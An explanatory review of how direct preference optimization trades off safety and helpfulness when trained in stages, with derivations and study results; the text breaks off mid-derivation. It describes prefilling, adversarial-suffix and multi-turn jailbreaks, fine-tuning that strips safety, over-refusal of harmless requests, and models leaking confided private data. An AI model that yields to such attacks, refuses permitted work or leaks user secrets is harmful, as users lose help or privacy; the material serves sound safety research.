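# Direct Preference Optimization for Safety and Helpfulness: Does Safety Training Survive Later Helpfulness Training?

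## Background: safety, helpfulness and training in stages

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. DPO raises the model's probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. If annotators ranked the responses by safety, training pushes the model away from harmful output, and if they ranked them by helpfulness, it pushes the model towards doing what users ask.

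Developers usually want a model to be both safe and helpful, and they often train for one and then the other. A team might run DPO on safety pairs, confirm that the model is safer, and then run DPO on helpfulness pairs. If nearly all of the safety gain survives the second stage, the team can treat safety training as a step it completes once. If much of the gain disappears, the earlier safety test results no longer apply to the final model, and the team has to retest, change the order of the stages or keep safety data in every later stage. Published results on how much survives differ, partly because researchers mean different things by "safety" and "survive".

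### How developers train a language model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text, mostly from the internet. The resulting model can continue almost any document, including a toxic or dangerous one, but it is a poor assistant.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate example responses to questions and instructions. The model learns to respond like an assistant, but it gets no direct signal about which of two plausible answers is better.

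Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies that signal. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic used RLHF. People compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a separate reward model to give the response they preferred a higher score. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. A penalty limits how far the language model drifts from its starting point.

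The reward model is hard to train well, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a poor one can badly damage the training that follows. Rafailov and colleagues removed the reward model in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Their method trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with a simple loss and no reinforcement learning. A setting called beta (β) controls how far training may move the model away from a frozen copy of it, called the reference model.

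Researchers often combine DPO with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to save memory. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained about 1% of the parameters this way in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*.

Developers train in stages, rather than on all the pairs mixed together, mostly for practical reasons. As Bhandari and colleagues point out, developers collect preference data for different objectives under different annotation rules and on different kinds of task, and they want to add an objective without retraining from scratch. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, emphasize that each stage can have its own algorithm and settings, and that the safety and helpfulness datasets need not share any prompts. The reference model for the second stage is usually the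 output of the first. Beta then ties the model to its safety-trained version, so one might expect it to protect the safety gains somewhat.

The models in these experiments have usually had some safety training before the "first" stage. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, began with four open-weight models whose developers had already trained them for safety. Bhandari and colleagues began with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. The source model is the model as it stands before the first DPO stage under study. Its developer's earlier training is part of the starting conditions, and outside researchers can't easily isolate the effects of that training.

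### Helpfulness, and two meanings of safety

Helpfulness is the less contentious term. In each study described here, a helpful response gets users what they asked for. Bai and colleagues mostly let their paid crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful, but told them that lying didn't. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) gave annotators written guidance to put accuracy first, then relevant information without padding, then adherence to the user's instructions. For models that use tools, Plaut measured how fully the model accomplished the request.

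Safety has two quite different meanings in the evidence. In chat research, it mostly means refusing harmful requests, such as a request for instructions to make a weapon. The model only produces text, so harm occurs only if a person reads the text and acts on it.

An agent (a model that can operate software tools over several steps) can cause harm directly, even while carrying out a legitimate request. Plaut gives examples from ToolEmu, a benchmark of simulated tool-use tasks. In one, a user with a nearly full disk wants as much space freed as possible, and the agent has to infer that it should keep the important files. In another, a user reports a burning building and wants a fire crew sent urgently, and refusing could be one of the least safe responses. Safety here means checking records, asking about missing details and following proper procedure before taking a risky step.

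There is no strong reason to expect the two kinds of safety to respond to training in the same way. A model could refuse every question about explosives and still delete someone's tax records. Helpfulness training directly weakens a habit of refusing when it makes a model more willing to comply, but it may make an agent both safer and more useful if the agent learns to look up the right information before acting.

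### Where the two objectives conflict

Helpfulness and safety conflict most clearly on harmful requests. The annotation handbook of Ji and colleagues uses the example of a user who asks how to build a bomb. A more accurate, complete and responsive answer does better on every component of helpfulness but worse on safety.

Bai and colleagues found the same conflict in their reward models. Models trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse was also true. A model that knew nothing about the other quality would score near 50%, so a score far below that means the model was systematically picking the wrong response. However, reward models trained on a mixture of the two kinds of data learned to judge both qualities, and larger models handled the mixture better.

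Safety training can also go too far and cause over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Many of Bai and colleagues' early models were overcautious in a related way, recommending therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure at all. They thought this happened because models learn to score very well on harmful prompts much more easily than they learn to be helpful. A model only has to say that it can't answer, which requires little more than recognising that a prompt looks dangerous.

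Their data made this worse. When probing for harmful behaviour, crowdworkers chose the *more* harmful response at each turn, and the conversation continued from there. The model therefore saw many responses to avoid but very few good replies to harmful requests, such as explaining the problem and trying to talk the user out of it. The team partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

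Other researchers changed how the training data was labeled. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers told crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful harmless responses to evasive ones. They suspected that this was why the harmlessness scores of models trained only on helpfulness were now much closer to those of models trained on both. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately so that the tension between them would not bias the labels. They also warned against over-optimizing for harmlessness. Even so, Wachi and colleagues report that models trained with the Safe RLHF method often give harmless but unhelpful responses.

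If a model refuses less often after helpfulness training, it hasn't necessarily become less safe. It may have started to answer dangerous requests, or it may have stopped refusing harmless ones, which is an improvement. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure refusals separately for harmful and harmless prompts.

### Two datasets behind the chat experiments

Much of the chat evidence comes from two public datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which set up the conflict in different ways.

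Bai and colleagues built the HH-RLHF dataset at Anthropic. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with language models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters, and compared two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness conversations, they asked for advice or help with a task and chose the more helpful response. In the harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, so safety training treats the other response as preferred. The first batch contained about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later batches were overwhelmingly about helpfulness. The labels are noisy, because Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

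The helpful and harmless pairs come from almost entirely different prompts. Bhandari and colleagues found that only 0.86% of prompts overlapped in the subsets they trained on, and that no pair appeared with its ranking reversed. Helpfulness training on these data therefore never explicitly trains the model to reverse a safety ranking, so any decline in safety must have a less direct cause, such as a general shift towards compliance that spreads to prompts outside the helpfulness data.

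In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, annotators rank the same two responses on helpfulness and on safety. Ji and colleagues collected 44,600 prompts and 166,800 preference judgements, some of which combine the two objectives in a single ranking. Language models wrote over three quarters of the prompts, working from examples in 19 categories of harm. Llama models wrote the responses, and 28 annotators judged them with suggestions from GPT-4.

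Ranking the same pair of responses for both helpfulness and safety can produce directly contradictory labels. Suppose a user asks how to change a light bulb above a staircase without a ladder. One response explains how to balance a chair on the landing, reach the fitting and swap the bulb. The other says only to wait and borrow a suitable ladder. An annotator ranking by helpfulness could reasonably prefer the first response because it answers the question, while one ranking by safety would prefer the second. DPO on the safety label raises the probability of the second response relative to the first, and DPO on the helpfulness label then pushes that relative probability back down.

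For some real pairs in the dataset, the same response is preferred for both safety and helpfulness. In one example from Ji and colleagues, a user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response explains how, and the other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests consulting a lawyer. The second is preferred on both objectives, so helpfulness training on this pair would reinforce the earlier safety training.

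The rankings do flip in another printed case, about breaking into a government database, but the annotators marked both responses as unsafe and equally severe. The "safer" response is only safer than the other one. DPO trains on which response ranks higher and has no separate signal that both are bad, so a safety stage built from many such pairs could raise the relative probability of unsafe responses.

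A researcher's choice of pairs therefore matters as much as the choice of dataset. In the selection that Bhandari and colleagues used, many safety pairs matched a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer, while the preferred responses in the helpfulness pairs were mostly benign. This selection gives a strong safety signal and probably less direct conflict between safety and helpfulness than one might expect from two rankings per pair.

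### Forgetting, and what it means for safety to persist

A neural network stores what it has learned in shared weights. Later training changes those weights to suit new data and can damage earlier learning, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Partial loss is also common, and Bhandari and colleagues distinguish it from total loss. They call forgetting partial when a score falls after the second stage of training but stays above the original model's score. Bai and colleagues cite evidence that larger models are much less vulnerable to forgetting. Plaut, like Bhandari and colleagues, studied models of roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so their results may overstate how much the largest models forget.

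Researchers who say that safety training "persists" can mean at least three things. Some look at scores on fixed responses. Bhandari and colleagues take test pairs of pre-written responses and compute how strongly the model favours the preferred one, without having the model generate any text. These scores are precise and repeatable, but a model can keep ranking a refusal above one particular harmful answer and still produce a different harmful answer when asked.

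Scoring what an agent does comes closer to measuring what users experience. Plaut lets the trained agent attempt tasks and has other language models score its actions for safety and helpfulness. The results depend on the judges and the tasks, and a stable average score can hide a few serious failures.

Persistence can also mean that safety behaviour survives further training, including training meant to remove it. Chat models have a poor record on this. Plaut reviews studies in which researchers removed safety behaviour with a small number of adversarial examples, and others in which training on benign data weakened it. A model could do well on fixed responses and behave safely in every test, but still lose that behaviour after brief hostile fine-tuning.

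## How DPO works, and what it does with one objective alone

DPO widens the gap between the probabilities of a preferred and a rejected response, but it doesn't guarantee that the preferred response becomes more likely. A model can therefore finish safety training with excellent training scores and still refuse less often than it did before. It makes sense to check whether a single stage of training improved safety before asking whether later training erased the improvement.

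### From preferences to a loss function

The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* starts with a model of how people choose between two answers. The Bradley-Terry model gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward. If $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one, the probability that an annotator ranks them that way is

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

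Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has about a 95% chance. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 10 to both doesn't change either response's chance of winning.

RLHF looks for the model that earns the most reward on average while staying close to the reference model. For each prompt, it maximizes

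$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the language model being trained, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the responses the policy writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior diverges. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

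This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by $\beta$ and moving the reward inside the logarithm turns it into a constant minus the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. It takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. If one response has a reward 0.5 higher than another, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the first over the second by about 2.7 when $\beta = 0.5$, and by about 148 when $\beta = 0.1$.

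Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The awkward last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model only uses the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. Putting the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ gives a formula for how probable the annotator's choice was. DPO minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the preference pairs:

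$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_w - \beta\,\Delta_l\big)$$

Here $\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ is the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model for the preferred response, and $\Delta_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected one. The expression in the brackets is the reward margin. Each half acts as the reward for one response, so the language model also serves as its own reward model.

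In theory, the cancellation does no harm because, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. In practice, developers train on a limited set of pairs, and the loss on each pair depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. Models that give the preferred response very different probabilities can therefore have the same loss.

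### The gradient, beta and the reference model

Write $\hat r(x,y)$ for $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the reward implied by the model. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\; \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[g_w - g_l\big]$$

Here $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Training steps move against the gradient of the loss, so the bracket pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, with equal weight on each. The $\sigma$ factor sets the strength of the push. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, because the policy and the reference model are identical, then moves toward 1 if the model comes to rank the pair the wrong way round and toward 0 as the margin in favor of the preferred response grows. Rafailov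 and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this factor.

Beta affects training mainly by scaling the margin. For a margin of 1.3, the log-probability gap between the two responses has to grow by 13 when $\beta = 0.1$ and by 130 when $\beta = 0.01$. With a lower beta, the loss therefore keeps pushing the gap wider for longer, and the model can move further from its starting point. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 in pilot runs and settled on 0.01.

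Enough training can still take the model far from its reference at any beta, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The KL penalty in the theory averages over responses sampled from the policy, but DPO never samples from the policy during training and computes log-ratios only for responses in the dataset. The loss therefore doesn't directly measure drift on other responses.

The reference model is usually the supervised fine-tuned model that DPO starts from. The original recipe also samples both responses in each pair from that model. When developers use a public dataset of responses from other models, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on the preferred responses to bring the reference model closer to the data.

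### A worked safety pair

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and the pair consists of a safe refusal and an unsafe answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, training might change the log-probabilities like this:

| | Safe response | Unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −40 | −38 |
| Log-probability after training | −41 | −52 |
| Change | −1 | −14 |
| Change × β | −0.1 | −1.4 |

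The margin is −0.1 − (−1.4) = 1.3. The loss falls from 0.693, its value at a margin of zero, to about 0.241. The reference model was about seven times as likely to write the unsafe response as the safe one, while the trained model is about 60,000 times as likely to write the safe response as the unsafe one. Training appears to have succeeded by any measure that compares the two responses.

However, the safe response has also become less likely, by a factor of about 2.7. The margin and the loss would have been the same if training had raised the safe response to −28 and lowered the unsafe response only slightly, to −39.

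Probabilities must sum to one, so the probability these two responses lost went to other responses. The DPO loss on this pair is 0.241 whether that probability went to refusals with different wording, which would be harmless, or to other ways of answering the dangerous question, which would mean the safety stage made the model less safe.

Preference accuracy has a related weakness, because it measures change from the reference model. If training left the safe response's log-probability at −40 and lowered the unsafe one's from −38 to −39, the margin would be 0.1 and the pair would count as correct. The model would still be 2.7 times as likely to write the unsafe response.

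### When training to refuse reduces refusals

During DPO training, the average log-probability of the preferred responses can fall even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

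Displacement is common in ordinary helpfulness training. In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a large general preference dataset. The rewards of the preferred responses rose at first and then declined continuously. Razin and colleagues suspect that displacement is often benign in helpfulness training, since DPO has a good record of improving general instruction following.

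DPO training meant to increase refusals instead reduced them in two models that already had some safety training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and the refusal was preferred. If both responses were of the same type, a reward model picked the better one. Training on these pairs cut Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

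The problem came from the preference pairs. The models were already fairly safe, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. DPO then made the slightly worse refusal less likely, and the probability moved towards complying. This wasn't a trade-off with helpfulness, since refusal was the only goal.

A bit of algebra shows how this can happen. As before, let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small training step on a single pair changes the log-probability of the preferred response in proportion to

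$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

The first term raises the probability of the preferred response. The second is a side effect of lowering the probability of the rejected response, and it is large when both responses depend on the model's weights in similar ways. If the second term is larger than the first, the preferred response becomes less likely.

Razin and colleagues produced the effect using a single prompt with one-word answers. They trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. A language model picks its next token by comparing an internal vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Training on this pair moves the internal vector in the direction of the stored vector for "No" minus the one for "Never". The subtraction removes much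 of what the two words share, including their negative meaning, and what remains may point towards "Yes".

For longer responses, they devised the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. A hidden embedding is the vector that the model computes at each position just before choosing a token. Let $H_w$ be the sum of these vectors along the preferred response and $H_l$ the sum along the rejected one. Then

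$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

The CHES score has the same form as the gradient expression with its sign reversed, so a high score predicts that the preferred response will lose probability. Computing it takes one pass over the dataset and no training. To test the score, the team trained models on sets of 512 pairs with low, medium and high scores. On UltraFeedback, the ranking by CHES matched the ranking by displacement perfectly. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final embeddings, were almost useless for predicting displacement.

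The team also used the score to fix this by filtering the training pairs. Pairs of two refusals, or of two harmful answers, tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. The team adjusted the score for response length, kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores and trained again, and refusal rates went up. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss also prevented the drop in refusal rates, but it raised them less than filtering did.

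The fix worked about as well when up to 15% of the pairs were kept, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. A team in this position would have to throw away most of its data or write new pairs with a clearer contrast. The second option also worked, as DPO on human-labelled responses from a range of other models caused no displacement.

### Why the push towards refusal fades

DPO has another problem even when every pair contrasts a refusal with a harmful answer. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, point out that the same shrinking factor multiplies both halves of the DPO gradient. In the worked pair, this factor dropped from 0.5 to 0.21 as the margin reached 1.3, and at a margin of 5 it would be below 0.01. The push to make refusal more likely therefore fades once the margin is large, even if the margin grew only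 because one harmful answer became less likely. They argue that, for safety, a developer wants refusal to become likely in absolute terms.

Their other criticism is that an update that helps with one training pair might also raise the scores of responses outside the training data, and DPO has no term that pushes those scores back down. Attackers can phrase a harmful request in endless ways, so the safety pairs will cover very few of the situations that matter.

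Their remedy, dual-objective optimization for refusal (DOOR), separates the two jobs. With $y_w$ as the safe response and $y_l$ as the harmful one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DOOR}} = -\log \pi_\theta\big(y_w \mid x \oplus y_{l,<k}\big) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The first term is supervised fine-tuning on refusals, with the first few tokens of a harmful answer added after the prompt (written $x \oplus y_{l,<k}$), so the model learns to stop and refuse even after it has started to comply. This targets prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. The second term lowers the probability of the full harmful answer. Its effect fades as that answer becomes unlikely, while the first term keeps its full weight throughout.

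A variant, W-DOOR, puts extra weight on the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "Sorry" or "However". It sets these weights by comparing the reference model with a safer model. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a DPO-trained model as the safer one, so they consider DPO good enough for locating where in a response refusal begins.

They tested the methods on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with harmful openings of 3 to 25 tokens. DOOR and W-DOOR kept the attack success rate low at every length, and the robustness carried over to multi-turn attacks and to attacks that append an adversarial string to the prompt. They also tested DPO with and without the added harmful openings, which helps separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the extra data.

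Constantly pushing the model towards refusal could easily cause over-refusal. To limit this, the team also trained it on ordinary helpful examples, which carried 80% of the weight in the total loss with their settings.

### Good training scores without safer behaviour

The clearest example of a gap between training scores and behaviour comes from a small model for Brazilian Portuguese. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports three failed attempts to teach refusal with DPO. In the most informative one, the team paired harmful answers written by the model itself with good refusals, using $\beta = 0.1$. Training accuracy reached nearly 100% and the margin reached 1.03, but the trained model refused none of 16 held-out harmful prompts.

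Likelihood displacement can't explain this result, because the preferred refusals became more likely. Their average reward rose by 0.85, which at $\beta = 0.1$ means their log-probability rose by 8.5, so a typical refusal became nearly 5,000 times as likely. That increase still wasn't enough, because a complete response has a minuscule probability to begin with, and a model that strongly tends to comply can remain very likely to open with a compliant word. Menezes and colleagues similarly explain that DPO scores two fixed sequences, while the first token the model generates on its own largely determines whether it refuses.

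The test used only sixteen prompts, so seeing no refusals is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 19%. The model has only 1.7 billion parameters and the team had few pairs, so larger projects may not have the same problem. The team succeeded with supervised fine-tuning on refusals, mixed with helpful and general examples. The second version of the model went from refusing about 1–3% of harmful prompts to 97.2% of 218 held-out ones. This fits Zhao and colleagues' case for training directly on refusals.

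The result also shows why margins should not be read as amounts of safety. In the first safety stage of Bhandari and colleagues' experiments, the margin was 0.925 on HH-RLHF and 14.071 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The margins differ because the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs have a clearer contrast, and neither number is a refusal rate.

The source of the responses also matters. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on the same 10,000 safety prompts, varying only the source of the pairs. They gave each model 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. GPT-4o graded the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as a successful attack.

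The safest models were trained on pairs of their own responses, the best and worst as scored by a reward model. Their attack success rates ranged from 1% to 29%. With the original human-labelled pairs, the range was 4% to 41%. When GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the preferred response and the model being trained wrote the rejected one, the range was 30% to 66%. The source of the pairs made almost no difference to scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests.

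The training curves suggest why. With GPT-4o's responses as the preferred ones, the DPO loss dropped to almost zero within the first few steps. A simple linear classifier could tell the preferred and rejected responses apart almost perfectly. The model could therefore reduce the loss by learning what GPT-4o's writing looks like, without learning much about harm. Wang and colleagues tried to find what distinguished the two sets of responses by removing one difference at a time, but none of these changes helped much. In the setting they tested, the attack success rate went from 51% to 49% after equalizing length, 60% after removing formatting quirks, and 53% after matching the responses for relevance.

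Razin and colleagues' CHES results show that the responses in a pair can be too similar, while Wang and colleagues found that they can be too easy to tell apart. These findings are compatible because they concern different ways in which responses can differ. The responses in a useful safety pair probably differ in harmfulness but are otherwise alike, as when the same model writes both and only one is a refusal. Wang and colleagues also got their best results from pairs that were moderately easy to separate, and they suspect that the hardest pairs to separate carry a weak or contradictory safety signal.

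The choice of test can change the results just as much. One of the Mistral models, trained on the human-labelled pairs, had an attack success rate of 4% when graded by GPT-4o and 90% on a keyword-based measure. Keyword-based measures look for stock refusal phrases, so a model that deflects requests in its own words can fail on nearly every prompt.

### What helpfulness training does to safety in chat

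DPO on safety data alone can make a model safer, but it can also make it much less helpful. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (2024) compares models built from pretrained Mistral-7B using DPO on either safety data or helpfulness data. The safety-trained model gave harmless responses to 96.9% of prompts meant to elicit harmful text, compared with 62.9% for the helpfulness-trained model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of helpfulness, the safety-trained model scored 4.3 and the other 11.0. Plaut found a similar trade-off among tool-using agents, with safety and helpfulness negatively correlated across training configurations ($R^2 = 0.77$).

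The comparison shows that the two kinds of data lead to different safety scores, but it includes no score from before DPO. It therefore doesn't show how safe either model was at the start, or that helpfulness training removed a third of the model's safety. Some of the gap may also come from the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. The team's own fine-tuning included safety data, whereas the helpfulness-trained model was an existing public release, Zephyr-7B-beta.

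The gap also appeared only in what the models wrote. On multiple-choice and similar tests of whether a model recognizes bias, toxicity and unethical behaviour, the helpfulness-trained model scored slightly higher, 59.1 to 56.4, so both models could apparently identify harmful content about equally well.

Ivison and colleagues do have a score from before DPO, which makes theirs the most useful study here. They started from TÜLU 2 13B, an open model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and ran DPO separately on 14 preference datasets. These are some of the results:

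| DPO data | Pairs | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (TÜLU 2 13B) | – | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 91.9 | 52.8 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 92.6 | 44.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 93.1 | 45.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 20,465 | 67.3 | 50.8 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 34,269 | 58.1 | 50.7 |

In this experiment, DPO on UltraFeedback improved instruction following by more than eight points and left the model's safety scores where they were, even though the dataset has no dedicated safety labels. Its labels cover instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) lists toxicity, stereotyping and privacy among the risks that the dataset doesn't adequately address.

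Training on two datasets from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare the answers of two chatbots, lowered safety by 24 and 34 points. It also improved instruction following less than UltraFeedback did. The amount of training can't explain the drop in safety, since UltraFeedback has more pairs than either Chatbot Arena set. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. If so, the new labels directly rewarded unsafe behaviour, rather than causing the model to forget its safety training as a side effect of learning something else.

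The training method also had some effect on safety. On the 2023 Chatbot Arena data, proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm in standard RLHF, lowered safety to 79.4, while DPO lowered it to 67.3. On the other four datasets compared, the two methods ended within a point of each other.

Safety also varied with the prompts used within a single dataset. The safety score fell to 87.5 when the team trained only on the part of UltraFeedback whose prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had shared online. It was 92.2 when they trained only on the part built from questions with false premises. These differences may not mean much, because they are small compared with the Chatbot Arena results and the subsets varied in size.

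The safety score averages two tests. ToxiGen prompts the model to produce hateful text about particular groups, and a classifier checks whether it does. XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them, and its score drops both when a model answers the unsafe prompts and when it refuses the safe ones. The safety score could therefore stay the same even if the model gave more harmful answers, as long as it also refused fewer safe prompts. Neither test involves jailbreaks, so the results don't show whether the safety that survived would withstand a determined attacker.

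Training on mixed preference data can also affect kinds of safety that refusal tests don't measure. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on the combined helpful and harmless pairs in HH-RLHF. They tested each model before any fine-tuning, after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, and after DPO or PPO, to show which stage caused each change.

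Toxicity changed little overall, rising slightly during supervised fine-tuning and falling again during DPO. The training data explain this pattern well. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the preferred responses as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the preferred responses, including the toxic ones, while DPO also pushes it away from the rejected responses, which are toxic more often.

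The models' rate of agreement with a set of 1,152 stereotyped statements also rose from under 40% to over 80%, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers think the helpfulness data taught the models to go along with whatever users say.

That habit may also explain what looks like the study's best result. On 983 descriptions of immoral acts, the share that the models failed to recognize as wrong fell from 56.8% to 40.3% after DPO. But the test asked whether each act went against human morality, and the correct answer was always yes. A model that had become more inclined to say yes would do better on this test and worse on the stereotype test, without any change in its moral judgement.

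Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, fell by about 25% on average across the models and both algorithms. But Ivison and colleagues found that truthfulness rose from 56.6 to 65.6 after DPO on HH-RLHF. They had the model answer the same benchmark's questions in its own words and required the answers to be informative as well as true. They also started from a model that already followed instructions. It's hard to say which difference matters more, but most of the decline Li and colleagues measured happened before DPO began.

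Privacy is the one area where most of the harm came from the preference stage itself. In this test, the user told the model a piece of personal information, stressed that it must stay private, and then asked for it. Leaks increased by about 12% on average, mainly during DPO or PPO. Li and colleagues suggest that the comparisons probably made the models more likely to comply with the latest request. If so, a general shift towards compliance was enough to override the user's earlier instruction, even without training pairs that rewarded leaking secrets.

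## What theory predicts when one stage follows another

The mathematics of DPO predicts that, under ideal conditions, helpfulness training adds its effect to that of earlier safety training without erasing it, and the order of the stages makes no difference. Real training departs from those conditions. Helpfulness training on its own can make a model more compliant, so it might undo much of the earlier safety training. According to a rival theory, later training tends to pull a model back towards its pretraining.

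### Why the rewards add

Wachi and colleagues proved the central result while developing a method called SACPO (stepwise alignment for constrained policy optimization). They start from a constrained problem. The model should earn as much helpfulness reward $r$ as it can, minus the usual KL penalty, while its average safety reward $g$ stays at or above a threshold $b$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[g(x,y)] \ge b$$

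A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ moves the constraint into the objective. The developer maximizes $r + \lambda g$ minus the KL penalty, with $\lambda$ just large enough for the best policy to meet the threshold. This works if at least one policy strictly exceeds the threshold. That requirement is mild, because a model that refuses anything doubtful would usually satisfy it.

The sum $r + \lambda g$ is itself a reward function, so the exact solution behind DPO applies to it:

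$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r+\lambda g)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r/\beta}\; e^{\lambda g/\beta}$$

The first two factors on the right are, up to normalization, the best policy for helpfulness alone. Calling that policy $\pi_r$ gives Theorem 1:

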